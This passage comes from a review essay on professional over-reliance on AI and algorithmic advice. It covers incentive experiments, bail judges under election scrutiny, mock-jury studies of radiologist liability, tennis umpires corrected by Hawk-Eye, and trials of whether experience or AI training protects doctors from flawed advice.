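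The surge came as AI writing tools spread, but that does not show that the tools wrote the papers. Companies that sell ready-made papers could have produced many of them, and software for downloading the survey data had become easier to use. The timing also fits poorly with the simplest version of the promotion account, because most of the increase came after the Chinese government told institutions to put less weight on papers. Either many hospitals kept their old requirements, or the change in the rules mattered less than how easy papers had become to write.

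A formulaic paper is not always a sign of over-reliance on AI, because its author may know that the finding is weak and publish it anyway to get promoted. Invented references are clearer evidence, since an author gains nothing from citing a paper that does not exist and could discover the mistake with a quick search. A good study would compare doctors at Chinese hospitals that dropped the publication requirement with doctors at hospitals that kept it. It would count invented references per paper, because doctors who no longer need papers will write fewer. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence on publications shows how a career system can affect the amount of research published, but not yet how it affects the checking of AI output.

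### Paying people to think for themselves

If people do what employers reward, then changing the reward should change how they use AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this directly. They began with a model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

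Suppose a professional gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and counts the effort of working independently as a loss of 0.2 points. If they would be right 85% of the time on their own, they will accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. Accepting a less accurate AI's answer makes sense for the professional, who would have to do all the extra work, but not for an employer who cares only about accuracy. Larger rewards and penalties would narrow this 10-percentage-point gap, as would a bonus for correct independent work. In this example, a bonus of about 0.24 points would close it.

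In the experiment, 180 people recruited online had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they solved the image themselves. The last group earned 3 pence plus a bonus of 6 pence, but only got the bonus on images where the AI's confidence was low.

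| Payment | AI's answer accepted without trying | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Flat bonus for solving | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people accepted without trying. Their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but the overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people are normally too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Even the 7.4-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is less certain than it looks. Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often on images where it was usually better than they were.

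The flat bonus also led to some gaming. People in that group chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, since they were attempting nearly every image, including the easy ones. But several admitted choosing to solve images just to collect the bonus. A firm that rewarded employees for overriding AI, or for ticking a box to confirm that they had checked it, could expect the same.

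Paying for correct answers, however people reach them, is harder to game. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), such payments made participants less willing to rely on AI advice and more likely to answer correctly, though they were still less ready to admit ignorance than when no AI was available. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised human raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on an AI assistant. A bonus can only help people who could do better by trying harder, and some of these raters may already have been doing their best.

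Promotion rewards accuracy much less precisely than any of these payments. The experimenters knew the right answer to every question and could reward each correct response. A promotion committee reviews several years of work, in which many errors have never been discovered, and its records seldom show which AI answers a candidate checked. Larger rewards might make up for some of this imprecision, but none of the experiments offered a reward close in value to a partnership or a senior hospital post.

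## Does scrutiny improve decisions or only make them easier to defend?

Employers, courts and voters scrutinise professionals partly to improve their decisions. The accounts above differ on whether this works when an AI is giving advice. If people check more because they have to answer for errors, scrutiny should make them better at telling good advice from bad. If they follow the AI to protect themselves from blame, scrutiny should make them accept more advice, both good and bad. If they fear looking dependent on the AI, it should make them reject more of both.

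| Account | Effect of scrutiny when the AI is wrong | Effect of scrutiny when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer for errors check more | They reject the advice more often | They accept it at least as often |
| Following the machine protects a career | They accept it more often | They accept it more often |
| Relying on AI damages a reputation | They reject it more often | They reject it more often |
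| People do what promotion rewards | Depends on what the people who promote them value | The same |

Researchers can fully test these predictions only if they know when the AI was wrong. The share of advice people follow is not enough to measure over-reliance, because someone who gets better at checking the advice may reject fewer correct answers and so follow the AI more often.

### Judges before an election

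Elections increase scrutiny of judges at a time known in advance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used competitive partisan elections to study how scrutiny affects judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. They studied 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017 and 38 did not.

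The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants, but judges released about two thirds of that 20%. The judges facing re-election saw much the same mix of defendants as the other judges. For example, 43% of each group's cases involved a felony charge. Angelova and colleagues could therefore compare how the two groups' decisions changed from quarter to quarter.

Just before their re-election votes, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny of this kind will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

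This result counts against the image account, at least for judges, because they overrode the algorithm less when voters were watching. It is weaker evidence that their decisions did not improve. If judges had released 57% instead of 67% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, two more defendants in every 100 would have stayed in jail. If a third of those extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, misconduct would have fallen by about 0.7 cases per 100. The 17 judges heard about 860 cases in an average quarter, too few to detect such a small change. Their quick return to old habits after the vote is stronger evidence, since judges who had learned to use the algorithm better would have had no reason to stop.

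The judges may have become stricter in general rather than deferring to the algorithm. *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (Dippel and Poyker, 2019) found that judges impose harsher sentences during competitive re-election campaigns, though elected judges in several states don't change their sentencing. Stricter judges will detain more high-risk defendants, so they will seem to follow an algorithm that recommends detaining them. Comparing defendants just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes, as Albright did in Kentucky, could separate the two explanations. General strictness should affect both groups, while a wish to avoid blame should mainly affect the group that the algorithm recommends detaining.

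Following an algorithm can also mean being lenient. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, judges who followed recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. The two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate. In courts like these, an election might push judges to override the algorithm, because following it would mean releasing people voters want in jail.

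### Jurors who judge a radiologist

A lawsuit brings scrutiny after a patient has been harmed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study of how AI affects the verdict, in which Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Within each case, the radiologist's mistake was always the same, but versions differed in what an AI had found and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

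| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it; half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when the AI had caught what they missed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an older observation by the radiologist Leonard Berlin that may help explain why. Once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI's alarm also proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

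Jurors were not significantly more forgiving when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when there was no AI. But only about 130 people read each version, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate amount of protection.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist, clearly in the brain case and less clearly in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the false alarms better than that of the 1% figure, which makes the AI look very good. Perhaps jurors reasoned that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been hard to see.

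### What the verdicts encourage

Suppose that a radiologist thinks only about lawsuits, that every missed bleed leads to one, that losing one costs the radiologist 100 units, and that reporting a bleed that isn't there costs 5. With no AI, a missed bleed has an expected cost of 56.3 units, so the radiologist reports a bleed whenever its chance is above 8.2%, which is 5 ÷ (5 + 56.3). If the AI has raised an alarm, the expected cost of a miss is 72.9 units, and the threshold falls to 6.4%.

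A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed on a flagged scan at 8%, after taking the alarm into account, will now report a bleed for fear of the jury. The same radiologist would have passed a scan with the same 8% chance as clear if there were no alarm on file. If jurors always learned that half of the alarms were false, the threshold for reporting a bleed would be 9.3%, close to its level without the AI.

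Radiologists have a reason to go along with alarms they doubt, but little reason to relax when the AI finds nothing, because they face nearly as much liability for a miss as before. If they respond to this incentive, they should make more commission errors by accepting false alarms, without becoming more prone to omission errors. Patients would then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests to protect the radiologist. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird points to the anxiety, discomfort and expense of such tests. However, if radiologists currently dismiss too many correct alarms, the same pressure would correct some under-reliance.

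### Reading the scan twice

The research group's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied what the radiologist did rather than what the AI found. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

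In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing it. Among participants given the single-reading version, 74.7% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 52.9% of those given the two-reading version. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had worked without AI.

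The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so the extra reading made the decision easier to defend without making it better. In a real hospital, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might well prevent some errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to take longer but, in theory, to reduce automation bias. Their experiment didn't test this and, as AJMC (2026) notes, also left open whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

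A weakness of process accountability is that a hospital can check its log to see whether a radiologist recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but not whether the radiologist looked carefully. A radiologist who wanted only legal protection could glance at the scan, record an opinion and then do whatever the AI suggested.

### What other doctors think, and what doctors do

Doctors also have to justify their decisions to other doctors, who may be harder to persuade than a jury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to doctors. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They read about a cancer patient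 who was harmed after a doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting the AI's advice looked more reasonable than rejecting it when the advice was standard care. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice looked about equally reasonable. The averages make more sense if one compares doctors who gave the same dose:

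| Ratings by American adults | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support was worth 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and the support of ordinary medical practice was worth 0.29, so the two nearly cancel out when they conflict. This is better evidence for cover than the radiology experiments, because the treatment and the harm stay the same and only the AI's advice changes. It also suggests that AI advice does provide cover, but only a modest amount.

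German doctors granted it too, at least in part. They rated the non-standard dose about three quarters of a point higher when the AI had recommended it. The AI's support made a smaller difference for the standard dose, and that difference could have been due to chance. The Johns Hopkins clinicians, by contrast, thought less of a colleague for using generative AI. But in Tacconelli's story the hospital had adopted the AI as a routine tool, so consulting it revealed nothing about the doctor's skill.

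These experiments measure the attitudes of people judging radiologists, and no radiologist in them read a scan under threat of a lawsuit. Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Radiologists do worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% of respondents said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. That worry could make a radiologist follow the AI, look at the scan again or order another test, but the survey can't show which.

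### Tennis umpires and public correction

Unlike the jury studies, professional tennis provides a record of real decisions by working professionals and an accurate measure of which ones were wrong. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call that a ball had landed in or out. A camera system, Hawk-Eye, then showed the landing point on a large screen in the stadium and overturned the officials' call if it was wrong. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could compare the officials' first calls in 109 matches without the challenge system and 589 matches with it.

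The study can show whether people make fewer mistakes when a machine may expose them in public. It can't measure over-reliance on advice, because officials never saw Hawk-Eye's answer before making a call.

After challenges were introduced, the officials mainly made different mistakes. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. The rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

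Almog and colleagues think the reason may be that overturning a wrong "out" call can lead to a second dispute. The call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision. Overturning a wrong "in" call, by contrast, usually settles who won the point.

Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so d in the earlier arithmetic was lower for wrong "out" calls. This means the officials were not just avoiding the error that was more likely to be exposed. If they were weighing the two errors against each other, a reversed "out" call must have felt at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call.

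After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned a call, tennis umpires also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close calls in that match, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call. The less skilled bail judges reacted similarly, becoming stricter in unrelated cases after hearing about a serious violent crime by someone on release.

Overall accuracy may have improved slightly. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, which could be chance. For shots other than serves, it fell by 2.3 points, a marginally significant result. These shots are much slower than serves, so paying closer attention may have helped. For serves within 20 mm of the line, among the hardest balls to judge, the error rate rose by 7.3 points. This pattern fits the idea that accountability improves decisions only where extra effort can reveal the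 right answer. The officials also showed no sign of taking less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes.

Formal career rewards don't seem to explain the shift. Hawk-Eye's data did not count toward officials' grades for the first couple of years, although good performance could still earn them assignments to later rounds. Public embarrassment may have been enough, as it was in Almog's experiment with video calls.

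The comparison is limited because tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, and the matches without them come from only seven tournaments. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events observed both with and without challenges, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. However, they cite early research on the challenge system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, which found that umpires' decisions also shifted when challenges put more pressure on one kind of call.

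### What decides the direction

Across these studies, scrutiny changed which mistakes people were willing to risk more clearly than it reduced the number of mistakes. Which mistakes they risk seems to depend partly on whether the AI's advice is on record. An AI's alarm can be used against a radiologist in court, or its all-clear in the radiologist's defence, only if someone kept it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images. Records can also discourage reliance. Freelancers on Upwork rejected more good advice when an evaluator could see how often they had accepted it. If the audience sees only results, agreeing or disagreeing with the AI does little to protect people from blame or improve their image, and being right is the best way to look good.

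The effect of scrutiny also depends on which errors become visible and how unpleasant they are. As with lenient and harsh bail decisions, one mistake is often far more visible than the other. A missed bleed can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary scan seldom does. When scrutiny falls on only one of two possible errors, people can easily protect themselves by making the other error more often, without checking anything more carefully.

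In doubtful cases, people are likely to do what their audience respects. Voters may respect strictness, jurors may respect a second look at the scan, and clients may respect a worker who doesn't seem to need the AI. The cover and image accounts can therefore both be true of the same person. A young radiologist might accept a doubtful AI alarm because of what a jury would think, but reject a sound AI suggestion in front of the senior doctor who will decide whether to give them a permanent job.

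### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would use practising radiologists and scans for which the correct diagnosis is known. Each radiologist would read 100 scans with an AI that was wrong on 20 of them, with 10 false alarms and 10 missed findings. The errors would have to be ones a careful reader could catch. Software would record how long the radiologist spent on each scan and which images they opened.

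The researchers would randomly assign radiologists to different kinds of scrutiny. Some would work without any review. A panel of senior radiologists or a malpractice lawyer would review the others' work. Reviewers would differ in whether they saw the AI's advice as well as the final diagnoses, and in whether they looked for false alarms as well as missed abnormalities. The results would need to have consequences for the radiologists, such as being included in their annual appraisals.

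The main outcomes would be the share of wrong advice that radiologists accepted and the share of right advice that they rejected. If both fell, scrutiny would have improved checking. If radiologists accepted more wrong advice and rejected less right advice, they would be following the AI to protect themselves from blame. The reverse would point to concern about how relying on AI makes them look. A separate group would read the scans without AI, to show how many of the errors radiologists could catch unaided.

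The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose radiologists accept 30% of the wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between individuals. About 50 radiologists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. Comparing every combination of reviewer, record and visible error would take several hundred people, so a first study might vary only whether the reviewer sees the AI's advice.

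The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* describes a plan to randomise scrutiny of about 50 bail judges in Texas, using public report cards that show how many people each judge detained and the racial gaps in those decisions. The trial was not about AI, but a similar one in a court that uses a risk algorithm could give some judges report cards on how often they overrode the algorithm's advice and others report cards on how their released defendants behaved. Researchers would need to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, because judges could otherwise improve the second kind of report card by releasing fewer people.

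## Do seniority and continuing training protect?

Senior professionals have seen more cases, and many professions require their members to keep taking courses or tests until they retire. If people over-rely on AI mainly because they can't tell when it is wrong, both experience and training should help. An experienced radiologist may need only seconds to see that an AI has mistaken a harmless variation for an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. In the earlier arithmetic of checking, experience lowers k, the time and effort a check takes. For professionals who trust the tool too much, training can raise p, their estimate of the chance that a check would reveal an error.

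The rival view is that over-reliance comes from limited attention, heavy workloads and the design of tools, and that rank and teaching barely change these. Its classic statement is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They concluded that both experts and novices stop monitoring an automated system properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. They said much the same of automation bias, which they thought training and instructions could not prevent.

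On this view, a long career with a good tool could make people less careful. Suppose an AI is wrong about one scan in 200, and half of its mistakes are eventually discovered. A radiologist who reads 2,000 scans a year with its help will learn of only five mistakes a year. As radiologists gain experience, they may come to see checking the AI as nearly always a waste of time.

In a newer review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) is more cautious about what the evidence can show. Sánchez found that, in studies of doctors working with AI, experience reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not remove it. Sánchez also argues that the one relevant randomised trial neither measures the effect of a training course nor shows that such courses are useless. Sánchez worked alone and did not try to find every study, so the review is more useful for its appraisal of the main experiments than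 for a count of the evidence on each side.

### Experienced readers and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

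Two newer experiments also compare career stages. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read 15 written breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Half were in their first three years of training and half in their fourth or fifth. For each case, some trainees saw a sensible estimate and others a badly wrong one.

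| Correct judgments | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: AI right → AI wrong | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Normal brain scans: no AI → AI's false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Treatment plans in written cases: AI right → AI wrong | 77.3% → 45.3% | (no such group) | 90.7% → 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three, but by very different amounts. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, while the senior trainees were hardly affected. One likely reason is that the trainees' advice was easier to check. They read descriptions that already named the suspicious features, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones, so anyone who knew the subject well could see the mismatch. A mammogram leaves more doubt about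 which features are present.

Other research fits this explanation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that AI had the most influence on X-ray readings, while doctors reading MRI scans tended to keep their first judgment.

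Two of the studies had few readers. Each group in the aneurysm experiment contributed only 30 readings of scans with false alarms, and the study of written cases had 10 trainees at each stage. The mammogram experiment had more readers, but Sánchez points out that its AI was wrong far more often than a real system would be, and that readers' mistakes had no consequences for patients. These differences from real work could bias the result in either direction, because frequent errors might make readers suspicious, while the lack of consequences might make them careless.

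All three experiments mainly measured how people respond to wrong answers from an AI. The attention view applies most clearly to omission errors, because nothing prompts people to check when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers could recognize these cancers, since they found most of them unaided. The study did not compare junior and senior readers, and it included an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that knowing the work is not enough to prevent omission errors.

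### Years in the job and skill at the task

A senior doctor may do better with wrong advice simply because they do better at everything. To separate skill from resistance to bad advice, a researcher needs to know how people would have done on the same cases alone. Let u be the share of the AI's mistakes that someone would have judged correctly unaided, and w the share they judge correctly after seeing its advice. The part of their own ability that they lose is

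(u − w) / u

Suppose a senior doctor working alone would be right in 80% of the cases where an AI tool gives wrong advice, but is right in 60% after seeing that advice, while a junior doctor drops from 50% to 30%. Both lose 20 percentage points, but the senior doctor loses a quarter of the answers they would have got right alone, and the junior doctor loses 40% of theirs. If a study reported only the accuracy after seeing the advice, 60% and 30%, readers could not tell how much of the gap came from over-reliance.

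The mammogram experiment has this weakness, because nobody read the 12 misleading cases without advice, but the aneurysm experiment doesn't. Without the AI, the least and most experienced groups each rated 19 of 30 normal readings correctly, so they seem to have been equally good at this part of the task. When shown the AI's false alarms, the least experienced readers rated only seven correctly, a net loss of 63% of their correct answers. The middle group had a net loss of 22%, and the most experienced group had none. Experience may have given the most experienced readers confidence in their own judgment as well as knowledge, but there were too few readers to establish that.

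Years of service also differ from skill at a particular task. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone diagnosed eight X-rays using written advice, which was wrong in two cases. The radiologists averaged 7.2 years of experience and the other doctors 6.0, so the groups differed more in the kind of work they had done than in how long they had worked.

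Radiologists resisted wrong advice somewhat better than the other doctors. About 28% of radiologists got both misleading cases wrong, compared with 42% of the others, and 28% got both right, compared with 17% of the others. Radiologists were therefore right in about 50% of the misleading cases and the other doctors in about 38%. But although radiologists were better at the task, wrong advice seems to have hurt them at least as much. Having correct instead of incorrect advice improved performance by 40.1% for radiologists and 37.5% for the others.

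Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice. Such a link would have been hard to detect with only two misleading cases per person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would get both right by luck and look immune to bad advice, and another quarter would get both wrong and look gullible. The actual results were close to this. The sample also included few older doctors.

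Rank and task-specific training are just as hard to separate in the study of trainees. All the senior trainees had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so their steadiness could come from either the rotation or the extra years. Even when the AI's estimates were correct, the junior trainees put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right category, a sign that many lacked the knowledge to contradict the AI. A hospital could find out whether the rotation or the extra years mattered by moving the rotation to the second year for half of its trainees.

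Juniors also have more to gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Keeping AI away from junior doctors would therefore prevent some over-reliance but cause under-reliance.

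None of these experiments tests the effect of holding a senior position. A hospital consultant can disagree with the AI without asking permission, seldom has a supervisor checking their work, and risks less from a single mistake. In the experiments, people of every rank answered alone, and their answers did not affect their jobs. The results show what people learn over a career, but little about how authority or a secure post affects their willingness to act on that knowledge.

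### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors after a course on AI. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of instruction on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

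Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The doctors had about 12 minutes per case and could look things up, so a reasonable check would have caught at least some of the planted errors.

The average understates how much the flawed advice misled the doctors who read it. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and both groups received sound recommendations on half of the cases. If the planted errors harmed only the doctors who looked at them, and only on the three cases that contained them, those doctors lost about 40 points on each of these cases (14 × 2 ÷ 0.7).

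Some of that loss came from lacking the correct advice that the comparison group had, rather than from over-reliance. A doctor who noticed a planted error and ignored the recommendation would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

Another trial by the same team suggests that AI help can greatly improve diagnosis. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors who had taken AI training diagnosed up to six cases with or without access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Even so, the doctors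 did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who always followed the model would have done worse in those cases.

Neither trial tested training, though both are easily misread as doing so. The report on the second concludes that its results underscore the need for AI education, but every doctor in it had received that education, so the trial shows only the value of access to AI. The trial with planted errors has the same limitation, because its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies that both groups would take the course and have AI recommendations. If doctors without the course would have lost 28 points, training halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it did nothing, and if 10, it made the harm worse, perhaps by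 making doctors too confident that they could spot mistakes.

Comparing the Pakistan trial with one by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, does not show whether training increased the gain from AI. Goh's fifty doctors, who had no such course as part of the trial, scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a much smaller gain than in Pakistan. But those without AI already scored over 30 points higher than their counterparts in Pakistan, so Goh's doctors had less room to improve, and the two trials used different models. Training might explain some or none of the difference in gains.

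Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also objected to the trial with planted errors on the grounds that wrong information from any source would have this effect. Gaube's experiment supports their point. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, though the label did not significantly affect how accurately they diagnosed the X-rays.

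This objection changes the explanation for over-reliance more than it reduces the danger. A patient is no better off if the doctor would also have believed a mistaken colleague. But if the weakness is a general readiness to accept advice, lessons about how language models work may not address it, and doctors may need practice in questioning any second opinion. The comparison with colleagues also leaves out how often and when doctors receive the advice. Doctors usually ask a colleague about a few difficult cases after looking at them themselves, while an AI can comment on every case before the doctor has formed a view.

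A trial could measure the effect of training by dividing doctors into four groups, according to whether they took the course and whether the AI advice they received was sound or partly flawed. If scores varied as much as they did in Pakistan, a trial of about 240 doctors would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that halved a 14-point loss from flawed advice. The course would also have to preserve the benefits of sound advice, since doctors who learned only to distrust AI would lose fewer points to its errors but more by ignoring sound advice.

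### Lessons about errors and practice with them

Skitka's simulated-flight research offers better evidence on teaching, because only some of the students were taught about automation bias. The lessons reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This difference makes sense if attention is the problem. A false directive gives students something to check, and those who remember the lesson can look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them of the lesson, and their only defence is to keep watching the instruments while doing everything else.

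The lessons were also brief, and the test came immediately afterwards. Skitka's experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit would last through months of professional work with a tool that seems reliable.

Many organisations rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka had reasons to expect this to work, since two people can look in more places and people often try harder when others are present. But people also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Students in pairs did no better than students alone. In a companion study at NASA Ames, professional pilots flying in pairs still showed automation bias, despite their experience and recurrent training. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it could not show whether having a partner reduced the bias.

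People may learn more from experiencing a tool's failures than from hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make mistakes, while others only heard that it could. Those who had seen mistakes later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but still not everything they should have. Participants who eventually followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

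This result qualifies the conclusion Manzey later reached with Parasuraman, because one kind of training reduced the problem, though it did not prevent it. The result also suggests that the order in which people see a tool succeed and fail matters. Dratsch's radiologists began with 10 correct suggestions in a row, which is roughly what a new employee would see in the first days with a good AI. A hospital could instead start new doctors on old cases, where they would make a few harmless mistakes by trusting the AI before they use it with patients.

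Tool design can help even professionals who have had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with such training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

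This supports the view that design matters, but besides directing doctors' attention, the traffic light gave them a second opinion on which recommendations were wrong, based on the average judgment of three other language models. It may also have worked unusually well because the researchers had inserted the errors. Other models could probably spot a mistake added to ChatGPT's answer more easily than one they would have made too. If several models make the same mistake, a green light could make doctors less careful where they most need to check.

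### What professions require after qualification

American airline pilots receive the training closest to the kind that Bahner and colleagues tested. Their recurrent training includes simulator sessions, where an instructor can make equipment fail without endangering anyone. Federal rules require them to practice flying by hand in a simulator with unreliable airspeed readings. Captains also have their livelihood at stake, since they are grounded if they fail a proficiency check.

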